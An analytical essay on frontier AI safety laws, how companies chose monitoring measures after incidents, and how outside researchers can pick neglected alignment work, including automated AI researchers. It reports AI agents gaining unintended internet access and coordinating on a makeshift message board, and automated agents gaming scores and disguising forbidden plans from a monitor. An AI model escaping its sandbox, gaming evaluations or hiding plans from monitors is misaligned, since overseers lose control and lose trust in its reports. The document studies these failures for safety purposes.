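The main laws on frontier AI don't specify which safety techniques companies must use. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out one way to comply. Developers who follow it must explain why each model's remaining risk is acceptable, which is close to making a safety case. The code gives output filters and transparent chains of thought as examples of techniques a company might use.

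California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. These laws make it harder for companies to ignore their own promises, but companies still write most of those promises themselves. A company whose framework includes little monitoring may therefore not be required to do much of it.

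OpenAI's experience shows how much such a law can leave open. California asks developers to explain how they manage the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices matched the Californian and European requirements. OpenAI said its processes covered this risk for internal models "in some cases". Two days before publication, one of OpenAI's agents had gained unintended access to the internet. Monitors that might have caught the July break-in existed, but OpenAI wasn't running them on those tests.

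In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, and these measures are also processes. An auditor might insist on evidence that a company's monitoring works, but one with a narrower assignment could confirm only that the company followed its own procedures.

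If American sulphur rules are a guide, requiring companies to use a particular technique would have drawbacks. A law that required every company to monitor chains of thought would give engineers a reason to make monitoring cheaper, but little reason to make it catch more. It might also keep companies paying for monitors after models had learned to reason without writing out their reasoning. A requirement to show that monitors catch, say, 95% of planted attacks would reward better monitors, if someone independent planted the attacks.

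OpenAI proposed something closer to this on 1 December. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate when a model was about to pass an agreed level of capability. At the first level, the test would focus on how well people can monitor the model, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Such a test could create demand for methods that no company is known to use, such as replacing a large model with a smaller one that reasons for longer.

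The plan leaves open who would enforce it. It would measure capability mainly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. thezvi reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. That body could try to settle such details.

### Whether companies choose what is quick and visible

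A less flattering explanation is that companies under pressure adopt whatever they can announce soonest. Shlegeris expected outside pressure to favour measures that satisfy a company's critics, and a two-week pause or a set of guidelines can satisfy them without changing much else.

Anthropic's weapons classifiers are the strongest evidence for this view. From May 2025, customers could see them blocking requests. But according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, they didn't run on contractors' conversations with its models for the next eleven months. Nobody outside the company could see the gap until Anthropic disclosed it in August 2026. The classifiers were ready and fairly cheap by then, so cost probably doesn't explain the gap. Anthropic may have overlooked those conversations, as OpenAI overlooked its hacking tests.

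OpenAI's monitoring is harder to explain as a show for critics, because it uses a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors and mostly happens where no customer or official can see it. Anthropic froze its training tasks for a month and didn't describe the freeze in detail until August. InfoCom reported that Anthropic has also delayed the pretraining of new models by six weeks, a decision it says it made independently of any security incidents. But companies choose which hidden measures to describe, and they have little reason to mention the ones they considered and rejected.

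After July, both companies expanded tools they could deploy within weeks, whether or not outsiders would notice, so speed explains their choices better than visibility does. Neither turned to a method that still needed years of research, and one crisis is unlikely to hold a company's attention for that long.

It is also too early to know how much of this will last. By December, OpenAI's expanded monitoring had been running for only about four months, and the incidents were still recent. DuPont's first search for CFC substitutes lasted several years, until the threat of regulation faded. OpenAI says that its pause hurt its competitive position, and that it paused without knowing whether other companies held themselves to comparable standards. After a year without incidents, managers may question whether a fifth of that computing should still go to monitoring.

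## Choosing alignment work outside the frontier companies

The frontier companies prefer tools that are nearly ready, which leaves a lot of slower research for other people. Outside researchers and funders have to decide which of it is worth doing, and many start by looking for problems that hardly anyone is working on.

### How much a small field is worth

A simple model of neglectedness assumes that progress grows with the logarithm of effort, so every doubling of the number of researchers adds the same amount. If n people already work on a problem, one more adds

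value = k × ln((n + 1)/n)

where k reflects how important and how solvable the problem is. The logarithm is 0.095 when n is 10 and 0.002 when n is 500. One more person therefore adds about 50 times as much in the smaller field (48, to be more exact), if the problems are otherwise alike.

The advantage is a little smaller for a funder, because each person she funds makes the next one less valuable. A grant that pays for ten people doubles the small field, which adds 0.69k. The same grant adds 0.02k in the large field, so the ratio falls from 48 to 35.

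A lower chance of adoption can remove most of this advantage. If companies have a 60% chance of using a result from the large field and a 3% chance of using one from the small field, the ratio falls from 48 to 2.4. If the chance for the small field is about 1.3%, the advantage disappears.

Low adoption and neglect often have the same cause. In a post in the Pragmatic AI Safety series, the machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks and a colleague rated several problems for importance and neglectedness. They gave the top rating on both to "power-averseness", getting AI systems to avoid gaining more power than a task needs, which only a handful of people were working on. But they accepted that it could make models less valuable, especially in war, and asked what military would want such a model.

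They also gave honest AI the top score for neglectedness, but expected this to change soon because other machine-learning researchers would easily see its point. Someone who joins a field of ten people and stays while it grows to 200 should base her estimate mostly on the later number, unless her early results help the newcomers. The model also fails for the smallest fields, because it assigns infinite value to the first researcher, who, as Cotra pointed out, has nobody to learn from and no audience.

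The AI safety field is still small. Longterm Wiki, which collects figures from other sources, lists 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, 600 of them in technical work, and $110–130 million in philanthropic funding in 2024. These are rough estimates, and they don't show how many of the 600 work for frontier companies. According to the wiki, the number of technical workers has grown by 21% a year since 2020. At that rate it doubles in less than four years, and under this model one more person then adds half as much as before.

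### What a job adds when someone else would take it

*'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), an essay by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. She seems to save 100 lives, but another surgeon would probably have performed most of the operations if she had chosen a different career. Some people concluded from such examples that taking a job at a good organisation achieves almost nothing, because someone else would fill it.

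80,000 Hours rejects that conclusion. It still thinks a person's true impact is smaller than it looks, but says you can't know how much smaller without investigating the particular job. The employer might not find anyone else suitable at the same salary. The best candidate may also be much better than the next, and the person who misses out can do something useful elsewhere.

Suppose Ana is the best candidate for a research post and would produce 10 units of progress a year there, while Ben, the runner-up, would produce 8. If Ana takes the post, Ben goes to a smaller institute and produces 7 units, instead of the 5 that Chloe would have produced there, and Chloe leaves the field. Ana's decision adds 2 units at the first organisation and 2 at the institute. Suppose there is also a 20% chance that the first post would otherwise have stayed empty, in which case all 10 of Ana's units would be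 a gain. Her expected contribution is then 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2 units a year, which she has to compare with what she could do in another job.

The calculation changes if the people involved have different aims. If Ana takes a job Ben would have filled, he might work on preventing pandemics instead, and how much that counts for Ana depends on how much she cares about pandemics. *Replaceability with differing priorities* warns that someone who takes a job an equally suitable person would have filled may mostly advance the priorities of the people they displace.

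In its early years, 80,000 Hours sometimes suggested that a person's direct impact in a job was typically near zero. It later apologised, partly because it feared that this had put people off joining high-impact organisations. A 2021 update added an interview and a reading list on how to analyse replaceability in practice but didn't withdraw the argument. 80,000 Hours suggests asking an employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you. If you can't ask, it recommends simpler questions, such as whether the employer does important work and whether the job suits you.

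It also argues against using replaceability to excuse harmful work. A researcher who thinks a company's capabilities team is dangerous can't dismiss her part in the team's work by saying someone else would have taken the job. She might do the job better than they would, and under many moral theories people shouldn't do harm even if it would happen anyway.

### What the companies were publishing by 2024

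A researcher who wants to avoid duplicating the companies' work needs to know what that work covers. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counts 80 papers on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorts them into 11 areas. It also considers whether reputation, regulation or the usefulness of the resulting AI systems gives companies a reason to do more in each area.

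| Area | What it covers | Papers | Share | Forecast for the companies' work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Better ways of training models on people's judgements | 31 | 39% | No large fall |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Understanding a model's internal calculations | 19 | 24% | No large fall |
| Robustness | Reliable behaviour on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% | No large fall |
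| Safety evaluations | Testing for dangerous abilities | 9 | 11% | No large fall |
| Power-seeking | Measuring and reducing attempts to gain power | 3 | 4% | Some growth |
| Honest AI | Getting models to report what they believe | 3 | 4% | Some growth |
| Safety by design | Alternatives to today's methods that are safer from the start | 2 | 3% | Continued neglect |
| Unlearning | Removing dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 | 3% | Some growth |
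| Model organisms | Deliberately building models with a fault in order to study it | 1 | 1% | Continued neglect |
| Multi-agent safety | Risks from AI systems interacting | 0 | 0% | Continued neglect |
| Control | Limiting the harm a misaligned model can do | 0 | 0% | Some growth |

The three incentives explain the top of the table fairly well, since human-feedback training serves all three. But Delaney and colleagues expected companies to prefer the parts of this research that were nearly ready for use over speculative ones such as debate. Debate could therefore be neglected even though the area it belongs to is the least neglected overall.

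They gave a different reason for each area they expected to stay neglected. Model organisms could alarm the public, encourage regulation and expose a company to lawsuits, since a court may judge the company more harshly if the company knew its products could be unsafe. Multi-agent failures are hard to blame on one developer, as Critch had also argued. Safety by design might take many years and produce less capable systems at first.

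### Problems with the count

In *IAPS*, a LessWrong post named after the institute that published the study, Stein-Perlman (2024) called counting papers crude because it ignores their quality. Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher, commented that the data missed about half of Google DeepMind's work in his field. Delaney replied that the missing papers were not linked from the company's website and that their titles lacked the keywords he and his colleagues had searched for. He left them out because correcting the data for only one company would have made the comparison inconsistent.

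The study counted some short Anthropic research updates because the company's website described them as papers, but it left out DeepMind blog posts that Conmy considered just as good. These errors matter more for comparing the companies than for ranking the areas. Adding the five papers Conmy listed in his reply would raise interpretability from 24% to 28%, leaving it in second place.

The figures at the bottom of the table are less reliable. One more paper would have doubled the count for model organisms. The zero for multi-agent safety leaves out relevant DeepMind research that didn't meet the search criteria, including a set of tests for cooperation between agents. The study also can't count research that companies keep private, which may be common in robustness, where a paper could help attackers. Strauss and colleagues also note that the study covers only research on systems before their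 release.

One reader asked why control wasn't on the list of areas likely to stay neglected, since it had no papers and companies seemed to have little incentive to work on it. According to the study, nothing about control conflicted with companies' interests, and they would probably take it up if outsiders showed that it was promising.

### How the forecasts have turned out

The forecast about model organisms was wrong for Anthropic. At least seven entries on Anthropic's alignment research blog between March 2025 and March 2026 involve models with deliberately created faults. In one, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and used it to test methods for finding such objectives. In a later one, researchers released 56 models with different hidden behaviours. Delaney and colleagues had allowed for this, because Anthropic researchers had pioneered the area and might continue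 working in it against the company's commercial interests.

They may also have missed an incentive. To test a safety audit, a company needs a model with a fault it already knows about, much as a doctor testing a new scan needs patients with a confirmed diagnosis. These models, called model organisms, became more useful to Anthropic as it relied more on audits. An outsider could have made this argument in 2024, but the publication counts would not have suggested it.

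Multi-agent safety has received some attention but still looks neglected. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind consider the possibility that general intelligence will first appear in a group of limited agents with complementary skills. They say this possibility has received far less attention than the safety of individual systems, and they want developers to test such groups in controlled virtual economies, with market rules, records that auditors can check, and ways to track each agent's reputation. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that teams of agents found more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did. That was the only one of the 19 entries on its alignment blog from January to July 2026 to focus on how a team of agents behaves.

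The agents in OpenAI's break-in that summer had used an improvised message board, which gives companies a stronger reason to study how their own agents interact. The break-in gives them less reason to study how their agents deal with another company's, because each company can still blame the other if something goes wrong. An outside researcher who studies those dealings is therefore probably much harder to replace.

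Safety by design has changed least. None of the entries on Anthropic's blog proposes an alternative to deep learning, the method behind today's models. But outside the companies, the British government's research agency ARIA has committed £59 million to a programme that seeks mathematical guarantees of safety, according to Delaney and colleagues. A funder who looked only at companies' papers would have thought the area more neglected than it was.

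The areas that Delaney and colleagues expected to grow have grown mostly at Anthropic. Since the study, Anthropic has blogged about control experiments, tests of lie detectors, and ways to confine dangerous knowledge to parts of a model that developers can switch off or remove. Control is the most encouraging case for outsiders. In 2024, the only paper Delaney and colleagues knew of that was explicitly about control was by Redwood Research, and companies have since taken up the idea.

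Critch's 2020 forecasts did well in the areas the study covered. He expected preference learning, interpretability and robustness to become much less neglected, and they were the companies' largest areas by 2024. He also expected companies to take up research on training several systems to interact, but expected problems between systems with different owners to stay neglected. DeepMind's work on cooperation and the study's count of zero for multi-agent safety are consistent with both forecasts. The study didn't include fairness, accountability or group decision-making, so it doesn't test his forecasts for those areas.

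### Working inside a company or outside

A researcher at a frontier company can use its unreleased models, computing power and records of real conversations. Delaney and colleagues think companies are especially well placed to use AI in safety research, because their best internal models are more advanced than those the public can use. An employee can also help engineers put her method into a product, which raises P1. Shlegeris's hopes for a few people inside the companies depend on this kind of influence.

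These advantages matter most for a method that depends on a company's own systems, such as a probe that detects dangerous requests. By contrast, Delaney and colleagues suggest that interpretability may suit universities, since researchers can improve its techniques on smaller models and publish the results. Even if universities can do this work, it isn't necessarily neglected.

The case for independence is clearest in safety evaluations. A company that designs its own tests has a reason to make them easy to pass. Paying an outside organisation only partly solves this, because the company can choose one whose tests are easier. Delaney and colleagues therefore think governments and philanthropists should support work on evaluations however much the companies do. On this view, an evaluation that duplicates a company's own can still be valuable, because the company couldn't influence the result.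 Regulators need such results before they can challenge a company's claims.

*We have no science of safe AI*, by the European think tank CFG, argues more broadly for public funding, on the grounds that the AI industry is unlikely to prioritise safety science and has shown few signs of doing so. That is too pessimistic about safety research as a whole, given what Anthropic has published since 2024, but it is more plausible for questions that no company can profit from answering. Delaney and Guest's *AI Companies’ Safety Research Leaves Important Gaps* also calls for governments and philanthropists to fill the gaps.

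Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote in a 2024 comment on Stein-Perlman's post that research outside the frontier companies had probably produced more safety progress in total than research inside them. He was judging quality as well as quantity and gave no measurements, and he works for one of the outside organisations. But AI control, which he helped to develop, is a good example in support of his view.

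Outside researchers still depend on what companies let them see. Strauss and colleagues argue that ordinary software for monitoring language models makes standardised outside access increasingly practical. They also argue that researchers will have to rely on partnerships if companies don't get the legal protection the team proposes. Insiders can lose access too, as three of OpenAI's safety researchers did when the company fired them in autumn 2026.

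Some arrangements combine work inside and outside a company. Anthropic's main 2026 experiment on automated research, for example, had a lead author who was both a fellow at the company and affiliated with a university. Fellows get some of the access employees have without having to stay, although the company still decides whom to admit.

### When AI agents can do the research

A researcher who asks who else might do her project now has to consider AI agents as well as other people. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that AI agents had outperformed human researchers on the open problem of how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The team said that alignment had far more promising directions than people to pursue them.

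*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended this to ten faults, including sycophancy, deception and power-seeking. For each fault, four agents first surveyed the literature. Then five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method and wrote a short paper explaining it. If a monitor approved the code, the agent used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the result, and the agents could read each other's findings before trying again.

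Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect one it closed. They combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so an agent couldn't do well by improving on only some of them. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third would score 43%, compared with 63% under an ordinary average. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general ability.

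The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults, including on a benchmark they had never seen, and the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Separately, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while each researcher received $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours, though the agents' figure excludes the graphics processors and the other programs.

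Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that AI agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with an average of 20% for the human proposals. But the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one. This smaller difference is more relevant to a company choosing a method, because it would care about the best proposal. The comparison was also unfair to the humans, who couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck.

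Even with these caveats, the result means some alignment work is much easier to replace. If a fault already has several good benchmarks and researchers can test a fix in half an hour, a company can have agents try hundreds of fixes. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results. In the logarithmic model, if ten people work on a problem and agents do as much as another 490, one more person adds about a fiftieth of what she would have added without the agents.

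Anthropic also tested whether a weaker model could align a stronger one. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data that closed 65% of the safety gap in an early version of Opus 4.8, compared with 72% for the released model. These close scores don't show that Sonnet could have replaced nearly all of Anthropic's normal training, because Sonnet had been trying to improve its score on the same kind of audit that produced the 65%, and the normal training also has to address faults beyond those ten.

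The agents needed benchmarks that someone had already built. When Chen and colleagues had them work on a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise, so choosing several good ones mattered. The agents also had no benchmark to work on when a fault was too new or rare for anyone to have measured it. Some faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each attempt would take far longer than 30 minutes. An outside researcher who finds such a fault and builds a reliable test for it would give the agents something new to fix.

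People also have to check the agents. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance, but in some it tried to disguise a forbidden plan. Chen and colleagues reported no methods that came from detected cheating. They warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection and that other agents might.

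Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues describe a problem in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that arises even when agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. Much alignment research has no clear measure of success, and human judgement of it is systematically flawed. An agent that learns to satisfy reviewers will mostly make mistakes that reviewers miss. Those mistakes may not resemble human ones, and some arguments may be too hard for people to follow. Agents built from the same model may also make the same errors, so five agents that agree could provide little more evidence than one.

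Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute conclude that developers need to train agents to do this kind of research reliably, and that the main ways of doing so are still unproven. Someone who helps people judge research they can't easily check is therefore less replaceable than someone who invents another fix for sycophancy. This work also becomes more urgent as companies give more of their research to agents.

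### A choice between two projects

Suppose a researcher has a year to develop either a way to train sycophancy out of models or a test that regulators could use to see how agents from different companies behave together. The numbers here are invented, and she uses the earlier formula, s × (P1 − P0), assuming that neither project does any harm.

A good method against sycophancy would remove 1 point of risk if companies used it. Before automated researchers, her work would have raised the chance of companies using such a method from 0.60 to 0.90, so it was worth 0.30 points. The test would remove 2 points of risk if companies used it, but her work raises the chance of that only from 0.02 to 0.12, which is worth 0.20 points. She would therefore have chosen to work on sycophancy.

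If companies can now use agents to find methods against sycophancy, P0 for that project might rise to 0.85. Her work on it would then be worth only 0.05 points, and the test would be the better choice by 0.15.

But another applicant may want the grant for the test. Suppose he would raise its chance of use to 0.09, which is worth 0.14 points, and would otherwise work on sycophancy, where he would add 0.04. If she takes the grant, they add 0.20 + 0.04 = 0.24 points in total. If he takes it and she works on sycophancy, they add 0.14 + 0.05 = 0.19. She should still choose the test, but the advantage of doing so falls from 0.15 to 0.05 points, and a slightly better third project could easily beat that. She should ask the funder who else is interested before she applies.
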